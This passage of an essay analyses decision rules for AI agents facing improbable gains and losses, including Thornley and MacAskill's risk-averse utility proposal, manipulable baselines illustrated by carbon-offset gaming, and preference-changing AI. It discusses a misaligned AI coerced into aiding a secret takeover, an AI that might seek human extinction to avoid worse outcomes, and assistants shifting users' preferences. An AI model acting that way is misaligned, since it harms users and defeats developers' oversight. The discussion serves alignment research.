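The neutral-level rule has the same defect, so it wouldn't protect a Pascal who thinks he may well go to heaven, or an AI agent that thinks its work might contribute to a cure for cancer. Subtracting the prospects the agent has anyway would solve this, but only by bringing back a baseline. The rank rule also bothers decision theorists because it violates the independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third prospect shouldn't reverse the preference between them.

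Few rules keep the same rankings when an unrelated gamble is added to every option. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) considers agents that prefer more to less, have continuous preferences and don't change their rankings when every option gains the same fixed amount or the same independent gamble with an average of zero. For these agents, the value of each bounded gamble must be a weighted average of the values that agents with constant absolute risk aversion would give it. *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (2026) proves a similar result for outcomes with several components. The rank rule doesn't have this form, so some unrelated gamble was bound to change its rankings.

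### Curved utility

An agent with constant absolute risk aversion maximizes expected utility, but each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the agent's wealth and α determines how quickly the curve flattens. Utility approaches 1 as wealth grows but never reaches it. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends that companies try to train AIs to approximate this function. Their main aim is to make it cheap to buy the cooperation of an AI that turns out to have the wrong goals. With α = 0.01 and wealth in dollars, an AI with this utility function would prefer a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of owning the universe.

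Maximizing expected utility here means making the average of e^(−αw) as small as possible. If we add an independent amount Z to every option X, then

E[e^(−α(X + Z))] = E[e^(−αX)] × E[e^(−αZ)]

The last factor is the same for every option, so it can't affect the ranking, whether Z is a fixed sum or a lottery ticket. A ticket for another prize therefore doesn't make this agent more willing to pay the stranger. Thornley and MacAskill add that this has a practical advantage, because trainers can tell whether an AI is choosing correctly without knowing how rich it thinks it is.

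If the agent pays c for a chance p of an unlimited prize, winning removes the e^(−αw) term, so paying is worthwhile only if (1 − p) × e^(αc) is below 1. The most the agent would pay is therefore −ln(1 − p)/α, which is about p/α for small p. For a one-in-a-million chance, this is $0.0001.

For a loss of L, the highest price the agent would pay to remove the risk is

c = (1/α) × ln(1 − p + p × e^(αL))

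When αL is large, this is approximately L − ln(1/p)/α. For a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion, it is $1 billion minus about $1,382.

The next table treats the utilities in the test cases as dollars and gives the most that each agent would pay.

| Case | Expected payoff | Rank rule, t = 1/10,000 | Curved utility, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | $1,000 | $0 | $0.0001 |
| Hazard | $1,000 | $1,000.10 | $999,998,618 |
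| Long-shot rescue | $1,000 | $0 | $0.0001 |
| Revocable ticket | $1,000 | $0 | $0.0001 |

At a price of $10, curved utility leads to the same four choices as the rank rule. But with curved utility, the agent would give up nearly a billion dollars to avoid the hazard, which has an expected loss of only $1,000.

A smaller α doesn't solve this. To refuse to pay $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of an unlimited prize, the agent needs an α of at least about one in 10 million. With that value, it would still pay about $862 million to remove the hazard. The designer can adjust only α, and any value that protects the agent from the promise also makes it willing to pay an extreme amount to avoid a loss of this size.

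The calculation also assumes that utility has no lower limit. If the agent can lose only the $500 it has, it would pay at most about 1.5 cents to remove the hazard, so it wouldn't spend $10 to protect the reactor. The proposal mainly concerns the AI's own resources, and Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying the AI in ways that give it other attitudes towards an employer's money, as investment funds do with their traders. A designer could presumably reward the AI for preventing accidents too, but then its attitude to the reactor would come from the payment scheme.

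Curved utility makes the agent indifferent to large gains that are quite likely, as well as to improbable ones. With α = 0.01, a 50% chance of any prize at all is worth no more than about $69. In later comments, Thornley notes that an AI with $500 already has 99.3% of its highest possible utility. A bonus for good work can add only the remaining 0.7%, so the AI wouldn't propose even an excellent plan if it carried a 0.7% risk of losing its basic pay. He suggests guaranteeing the basic pay almost regardless of which plan the AI proposes.

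Current models don't behave like this by default. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tested five models on 14 realistic scenarios and found that most were almost always risk-neutral. Opus 5 was the exception, showing strong risk aversion in six scenarios. The researchers suspect that models depart from neutrality when a story draws attention to indirect consequences or moral rules. Training can probably make a model more consistent. *Risk-Averse AIs* mentions early experiments in which risk aversion learned with small sums carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical ones.

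### Threats against an agent that dreads catastrophe

Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that such an agent can have an extreme fear of catastrophe. In their example, an AI's utility has the same curve, with w replaced by the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. The AI would turn down a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a 1-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI that cared only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out some worse fate. They therefore advise companies not to combine this utility function with the goal of maximizing welfare, unless rules, laws and instructions constrain the AI.

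Wei Dai objected in a comment on the proposal that anyone could exploit this fear. Suppose an adversary tells the paperclip AI to help it take over the world in secret. If the AI refuses, the adversary will launch red paperclips into space and then destroy the Earth, so that nobody can ever make blue ones. Giving in seems to be the best way to avoid the catastrophe.

Thornley replied that such an AI cares almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it. Making some blue paperclips with its pay would soften this one, and it loses its pay if the developers catch it helping the adversary. The AI should therefore give in only if

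P(threat carried out if it refuses) / P(threat carried out if it gives in)

is greater than

P(softening fails if it gives in) / P(softening fails if it refuses)

Suppose the adversary would carry out the threat with probability 2% if the AI refused and 1% if it gave in, so the first ratio is 2. If softening would fail 90% of the time after giving in and 30% of the time after refusing, the second ratio is 3, and the AI refuses. Thornley expects developers to win this contest because they can watch the AI closely and build a record of keeping their promises. The adversary's message might also be a test from the developers.

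Dai answered that some catastrophes can't be softened. If softening fails no matter what the AI does, the second ratio is 1, and the adversary only has to be slightly more likely to carry out the threat after a refusal. Thornley suggested extra pay for reporting threats and, if necessary, small counter-threats from the developers, though he was unsure whether developers would find those ethically acceptable.

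Thornley's reply is fairly convincing when an adversary wants something that developers already watch for, such as help with a takeover. It is less convincing for Yudkowsky's mugger, who wants only five dollars. Developers may not punish such a small payment, and doubting the mugger barely reduces what the agent would pay. For a threatened loss of $1 billion with α = 0.01, making the threat ten times less likely lowers the most the agent would pay by only about $230. At odds of one in 10 quadrillion, it would still pay more than $999 million. The rank rule is much less extreme. Under it, the agent would pay at most a hundred-thousandth of a cent to remove the threat at those odds. But a mugger can still get the five dollars by threatening a large enough loss.

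### Giving up on improbable rescues

An agent that uses either the rank rule or curved utility refuses the long-shot rescue, and no adjustment of t or α can make it refuse the promise but attempt the rescue. Subtracting 1 billion from every outcome of the promise gives exactly the outcomes of the rescue, so a shift-invariant rule must treat the two cases alike. A designer who wants the agent to treat them differently needs to define a zero point, either a neutral level or a baseline. Even a neutral level can't separate the revocable ticket from the promise, because their outcomes are identical.

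One reason to accept treating the rescue as an improbable gain is that the attempt will almost certainly fail and waste whatever resources it uses. Another is that every theory has some unattractive result. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory with transitive preferences must be either reckless or timid. A reckless theory gives up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something enormous, while a timid one sometimes passes up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The rank rule and curved utility give each option a single score, so their preferences are transitive, and they avoid recklessness about gains by being timid. Refusing the rescue might just be an unattractive result we have to accept to avoid that recklessness.

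Considering many cases together gives a reason to reject it. Suppose a million cities each face an independent one-in-a-million risk of destruction, and protecting a city costs 10. Another million cities each face certain destruction unless a rescue succeeds, and each rescue attempt costs 10 and has an independent one-in-a-million chance of success. Protecting the whole first group saves one city on average, and so does attempting every rescue in the second. An agent that uses the rank rule case by case spends 10 million on the first group and nothing on the second. It is hard to see why the second group's inhabitants should accept that.

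Pruss suggests trimming whole policies instead of individual decisions, since small chances may add up over time. This approach works for the cities as it did for the conversations about a new medicine. A policy of attempting every rescue has about a 63% chance of saving at least one city, so the agent makes the attempts. Trimming policies also distinguishes rescues from muggings to some extent. If one stranger makes a million promises, he is probably honest about all of them or none, so the chance that any of them comes true remains about one in a million.

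If an agent with curved utility and constant absolute risk aversion rejects each of a set of independent gambles, it also rejects the whole set. With α = 0.01, it values a million rescue attempts at no more than $100, though they cost $10 million. Thornley and MacAskill count this consistency as an advantage, because the agent won't decide to take risks after all when it realizes that it will face the same choice many times. Although this is reassuring in an AI that might attempt a takeover, it is a serious fault in one that runs an ambulance service.

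Evaluating whole policies doesn't help with a disaster that happens only once. If an asteroid is certain to hit the Earth and the only defence has a one-in-a-million chance of working, the rank rule still rejects the attempt, even if trying means a loss of only 10 and the impact means a loss of 1 billion. Most people would surely try, and few would think they were making the same mistake as someone who pays the mugger.

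## Who can move a baseline

A designer who gives her agent a baseline also has to ask who could move it. The mugger who rephrases his offer has a reason to try, and so do other people.

### An exact test

Suppose someone takes a step that costs them c and moves the agent's baseline from B to B′. Faced with the options now available, the agent would choose X if it measured from B, but it chooses X′ because it measures from B′. The step pays if

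(value of X′ to that person) − (value of X to that person) > c

These are expected values, calculated with the person's own probabilities. A baseline is manipulation-proof if no step that anyone can take would pay.

Under the test, an honest purchase isn't manipulation. If the stranger hands over something worth 20 in return for something worth 10, the agent agrees from either baseline, so X and X′ are the same. But if the agent takes its baseline from the wording, the stranger can get something worth 10 through rewording alone, without giving anything in return.

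A stranger can also move the baseline by giving the agent something. Suppose he gives it a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning 1 billion, waits until the ticket is part of the baseline, and then demands 990 not to cancel the ticket. The agent pays because it scores losing the ticket as −1,000. If the stranger is honest, the prize costs him 1,000 on average, which is 10 more than he receives. If he never intends to pay out but the agent still believes the one-in-a-million odds, he keeps the 990. So the stranger profits only if the agent thinks the prize is more likely than he does.

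Cost can also protect a rule that has no baseline. An agent that uses the rank rule will buy the promise for 10 if it already has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a little over 10 million. The stranger could give it that chance, but honouring the gift would cost him about 10,000 on average. A dishonest gift wouldn't work, because the agent doesn't trust him enough to believe it has a 1-in-1,000 chance.

| Who | Means | Cost | When it pays |
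|---|---|---|---|
| Counterparty | Wording | Almost nothing | The agent takes its baseline from the description |
| Counterparty | A gift or a raised expectation | The chance of having to honour it | The agent thinks the prize likelier than the giver does |
| Counterparty | Altered facts, such as neglecting a machine before a repair contract starts | The damage | The agent pays more for the larger improvement than the damage cost |
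| The agent | An action that changes what would happen by default | Any reward it gives up | Its later scores rise by more than that |
| Operator | The choice of default, or the design of the agent's training | Usually little | The agent's new choices suit the operator better |

The agent in the boiler example moves its own baseline when it starts the boiler. An operator can move the baseline more deliberately, for example by making refusal the default in medical conversations for fear of lawsuits. The agent would then ignore the small chance that a reply saves someone's life.

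An operator can also influence the people who train the agent. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes interfaces that change which behaviour people say they prefer, without changing the underlying rewards their answers are supposed to reveal. The interfaces are meant to make the answers easier for a learning algorithm to interpret, but an unscrupulous operator could use the same methods.

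### A dilemma

The designer seems to face a dilemma:

1. Either the baseline responds to events after the agent starts work, or the designer fixes it in advance.
2. If it responds to events, anyone who influences those events can move it.
3. Some of those people can do so for less than they would gain.
4. If the designer fixes it in advance, the world will change until the baseline no longer separates gains from losses as she intended.
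5. Therefore, every baseline is either open to manipulation or liable to go out of date.

Premise 3 is the easiest to resist, because some events are expensive to influence. If the baseline depends on the price of wheat, moving the world market would cost far more than the ten units in the agent's wallet. Premise 4 depends on how long the baseline has to last, and a baseline for a ten-minute negotiation doesn't have to last a year. The seriousness of the dilemma therefore depends on how much it costs to influence the baseline and how quickly the baseline becomes outdated. Environmental regulators have some experience with both.

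### Making a gas in order to destroy it

Environmental offset schemes pay people to prevent losses that would otherwise have happened. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), projects in developing countries earned credits for reducing greenhouse gas emissions, and polluters elsewhere bought the credits to meet their own obligations.

About a third of the credits went to factories that make a refrigerant called HCFC-22. Making it also produces a waste gas, HFC-23. Destroying a tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits, one for each tonne of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, destruction cost less than €1 per credit, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008.

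The CDM Meth Panel's *Note on AM0001* describes two limits that the regulators set because they saw that factories might make extra gas in order to destroy it. A factory could earn credits only on refrigerant output up to its highest annual level between 2000 and 2004. It also couldn't earn credits for more waste gas per tonne of refrigerant than its lowest annual ratio in that period, or 3% if that was lower.

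This baseline was frozen, but too late. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) point out in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* that the programme became public in 2003, while the baselines used data through 2004. Factories therefore had time to raise their output before the baseline period ended, and Munnings and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that factories did so.

Factories also treated the limits as targets. *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, analyses 19 registered projects. Most factories ran at or just above the highest ratio that could earn credits, although their ratios had varied much more before the scheme. Two factories produced much less waste gas per tonne of refrigerant during periods when they couldn't earn credits because they had already reached their annual output limit. One of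 them got its ratio down to 1.1%. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) reports the same pattern. The UN panel counted twelve factories that stopped production when they reached the output limit.

A rough calculation shows why this was tempting. A factory that makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant at a ratio of 3% instead of 1.1% produces an extra 190 tonnes of waste gas, worth about 2.2 million credits. Destroying the gas would cost at most €2.2 million, and at the 2008 peak the credits would have sold for more than €53 million. Even after China's 65% tax on this revenue, the factory would have made a large profit.

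Two factories are a small sample, and the panel notes that the ratio also varies with the catalyst and the factory's workload. But the panel adds that a lower ratio wastes less raw material, so without the credits a factory would have had a reason to reduce it. Deliberate gaming seems by far the most likely explanation for so many factories staying just above the cut-off.

#### Errors in both directions

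The frozen baseline also went out of date, which sometimes helped the climate. Refrigerant production was growing, so some factories would have emitted more than their baselines allowed for, and they destroyed the excess without earning credits. Munnings and colleagues compared both errors for 12 projects from 2006 to 2013. In their middle forecast, the errors almost cancel out: factories received credits for 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 that they would not otherwise have emitted, and destroyed 5,941 tonnes without credit. With other forecasts of what the factories would have done, the result ranges from about 118 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide equivalent to a saving of 503 million.

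That is a serious reply to anyone who says the scheme was a disaster for the climate. It's less reassuring to someone designing an agent, because errors cancel out only if nobody chooses among them, and a mugger makes only the offer that exploits the baseline's error.

#### When the payer knows the true baseline

Calel (2011), in a comment also called *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, argues that better information wouldn't have solved the problem. In his model, a developer first decides whether to build a polluting factory that is profitable only with credits. The board that issues credits then decides whether to pay for cleaning it up. The board knows that the factory wouldn't exist without the scheme. But once the factory is running, the choice is between dirty and clean production, so the board pays. The developer expects this and builds. The board could announce that it will refuse,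 but nobody would believe it. Repeating the game doesn't help either, because a developer who always builds gets the best result every time.

An asymmetric agent can end up in the board's position even if nobody moves its baseline. Suppose someone builds a device with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying something worth 1 billion, and offers to dismantle it for 900. An agent whose baseline is an uneventful day scores leaving the device in place at −1,000, so it pays. Its baseline passes the test, since the extortionist changed the facts and not the baseline, but the agent still loses 900. To avoid this, the agent would need a believable policy of refusing such demands.

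### Forests and habitats that might have been lost

Avoided-deforestation projects, known as REDD+, earn credits when less forest disappears than a baseline predicts. Many projects extrapolate the baseline from past clearing and keep it for ten years. West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, checked the predictions for 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Cambodia. For each site, they combined unprotected areas that had a similar history of deforestation and used later deforestation there to estimate what would have happened without the project.

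Only six of the 26 sites in the final sample showed evidence of less deforestation than their comparison areas. For the 18 projects with enough public data, the developers' baselines implied up to 89 million credits by 2020. Using the comparison areas as baselines instead reduced that to 5.5 million, about 6% of the original figure.

West and colleagues give three possible reasons why the baselines were too high, only one of which involves dishonesty. Developers may have extrapolated from an alarming period that didn't last, the causes of deforestation may have changed while the baseline stayed fixed, or someone may have inflated the baseline to sell more credits. In the Brazilian Amazon, government policy reduced clearing after 2004, so a baseline drawn from earlier years would have been too high even if everyone was honest. The six countries in the newer study had no comparable national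 decline, so West and colleagues mainly blame the methods for constructing baselines. Their comparison measures the size of the error but can't show whether anyone inflated the baselines on purpose.

West and colleagues discuss a 2022 study by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues that was more positive about the projects themselves. It found that deforestation averaged 0.2% a year in project areas and 0.4% in matched areas, a significant difference. West and colleagues reply that their own estimates for Peru and Africa are similar in size, but that their sample was smaller. A project can apparently halve deforestation and still earn far too many credits if its baseline predicted much more clearing than would have occurred without the project.

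Biodiversity offsets show how a baseline set in good faith can cause the predicted losses. A developer who destroys habitat may compensate by protecting another site that would supposedly have deteriorated without protection. *Lessons from 10 years of biodiversity offsetting in New South Wales* (Gibbons, 2017) reports that 82% of offsets in the state came from averting such losses.

The usual aim of an offset is no net loss. Maron, Bull and colleagues (2015), in *Locking in loss*, ask what the loss is compared to. Suppose a developer clears 50 hectares and protects 100 hectares elsewhere, half of which the regulator assumes would have disappeared. On paper, the 50 hectares saved cancel out the 50 cleared, but the region has gone from 150 hectares of habitat to 100. If nobody was going to clear the protected site, the offset saved nothing. As Pannell Discussions' *Environmental offsets 5 setting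 the baseline* (2025) puts it, "whatever is assumed will become the reality."

These schemes resemble an asymmetric agent because payments depend on a counterfactual that nobody can observe, and people who know how regulators estimate it can influence the inputs. But a factory profits from a worse baseline, because the scheme pays for the improvement, whereas the stranger profits from a better one, because the agent then counts refusing him as a loss. The regulators also didn't ignore improbable gains, so we can't infer from their experience how often an asymmetric agent would reverse its choice. Their experience does support premises 2 and 4 of the dilemma, and the HFC-23 case also supports premise 3.

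### Freezing, delaying and delegating

An agent could freeze its baseline before the other party acts, for example by recording each morning what an ordinary day would bring and using that record until the next morning. The stranger then can't turn his prize into a loss by anything he says at noon. But if the agent acquires a genuine ticket at noon, with the usual one-in-a-million chance of 1 billion, and someone demands 10 at three o'clock to leave it alone, the agent gives up the ticket rather than pay. The morning's record doesn't include the ticket, so losing it doesn't count as a loss. The agent also has to make the record before people know that it matters, as the HFC-23 factories showed.

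A better version ties the baseline to a fixed fact and lets the agent's knowledge of that fact improve. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* formally defines a learning process that an agent can't influence. Roughly, what the agent is trying to learn must depend only on how the world was at the start. For example, the baseline could be the condition of a bridge on 1 January. An inspection in June might correct the agent's estimate, but damaging the bridge in June wouldn't change its condition in January.

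*Reward function learning the learning process* describes an advantage of a closely related property. An agent with this property never pursues a policy that is certain to be worse by every standard it might be learning, so it wouldn't make everything worse just to get an easier standard. But a counterparty could still forge the inspection report, and the January condition may be a poor guide by December.

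Updating the baseline after a delay is a compromise. Suppose a ticket joins the baseline only after the agent has held it for 30 days, and a dishonest seller hopes to charge the agent 900 to keep it. If maintaining the pretence costs him 5 a day, he spends 150 and makes a profit of 750. A delay of at least 180 days would make the scheme unprofitable, but during that time the agent would let anyone cancel a genuine ticket. If the pretence costs nothing, the scheme is profitable however long the delay.

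West and colleagues consider the opposite approach, in which a project's baseline follows comparison areas year by year. This keeps the baseline up to date, but they warn that someone could degrade the comparison areas on purpose to make a project look better.

They also suggest letting government agencies set baselines for whole regions, so that the people who sell the credits no longer calculate them. An AI agent could similarly use a medical regulator's list of standard treatments as its baseline, which no patient or salesman could change by talking to the agent. But a company that got its drug onto the list would move the baseline of every agent that used it.

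A third party may also have its own interests. National governments regulated 97% of the projects under Joint Implementation, another Kyoto scheme, according to Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate*. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) estimates that about three-quarters of the credits probably didn't represent additional reductions, and that emissions may have been about 600 million tonnes higher as a result. According to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, three Russian projects in 2011 removed safeguards from their documents and raised production of waste gases to unprecedented levels.

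That sounds like gaming, but intent is hard to prove. In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, Kollmuss says that researchers "can not prove the fraud" and can only point to the facts. Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre rejects the charge.

International oversight did better in one respect, because the CDM's board approved a baseline that factories could exploit but suspended the method in 2010. CDM Watch (2011) describes a proposal to reduce the maximum ratio from 3% to 1% or 1.4%, and a later version of the method used 1%. By then, HFC-23 projects had earned about half of all the credits issued.

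### Requiring several baselines to agree

The agent could instead act only when several baselines lead to the same choice. If the free ticket counts as already held, the present situation and the outcome of doing nothing are baselines that lead to the same choice only in the promise case. The agent therefore needs a fallback for the other three test cases. If the fallback is to do nothing, the hazard stays in place.

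Asking a person is a better fallback for a reactor, where someone is presumably on duty. But a counterparty who can move just one of the baselines can create a disagreement between them whenever he likes. He may not get the wallet, but he can stop the agent from acting or overwhelm its operator with questions.

### Agents that can change what people want

The preferences that an AI system is supposed to satisfy can also change, and the system may change them. For example, an assistant could avoid disappointing its users by teaching them to expect less. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a model in which a person's reward function, the scores they would give to the system's actions, can change over time.

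In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes the idea and scores the first exposure at −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each further one at +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, the total is zero after two exposures and positive from the third. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the changed person can give a higher average score in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to change them.

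They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| Objective | How the system judges its actions | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each moment | Often rewards changing the person |
| Final reward | By the person's preferences at the end | Ignores earlier objections altogether |
| Initial reward | By the person's preferences at the start | Can lock those preferences in |
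| Natural shifts | By the preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving them, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time | As they are at each moment, but without altering how they develop | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | By the next step alone | Still allows quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
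| ParetoUD | No worse than inaction by any preferences the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Several of these correspond to the replies about baselines. Initial reward freezes the preferences that the system serves, so it has the same drawback as freezing a baseline. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, and he later changes his mind on his own, the system tries to change it back. Freezing also doesn't stop the system from influencing people. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so a system that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become one, although he will hate the life once he has it.

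ParetoUD is the strict version of requiring agreement. It picks the best of the policies that pass, so none of Bob's possible selves is made worse off for another's benefit. But in Bob's case only inaction passes, because his original self objects to every exposure. A tutor or therapist that had to satisfy every possible version of its client might be equally unable to act.

These are toy examples in which the system knows exactly how people's preferences will change. They prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often real systems would fail in these ways. The examples also use inaction as the baseline again. Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences someone if the person's preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing, so we need a baseline to tell whether the system has moved a person's preferences. They also note that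 a different story about Bob, with the same numbers, can make the influence seem desirable, much as the revocable ticket and the promise have identical outcomes but different histories.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further in *Constructive Alignment*, arguing that there may be no settled preferences to protect. They review evidence that people form preferences partly through acting, using tools and answering questions, so even asking someone what they want can change the answer. They therefore want designers to control how a system shapes people's preferences over time. The changes should be coherent, well informed and resistant to manipulation, and people should endorse them on reflection. These criteria are attractive, but a system that can influence preferences may also influence what people endorse on reflection, just as Bob would now say that the conspiracy theories showed him the truth.
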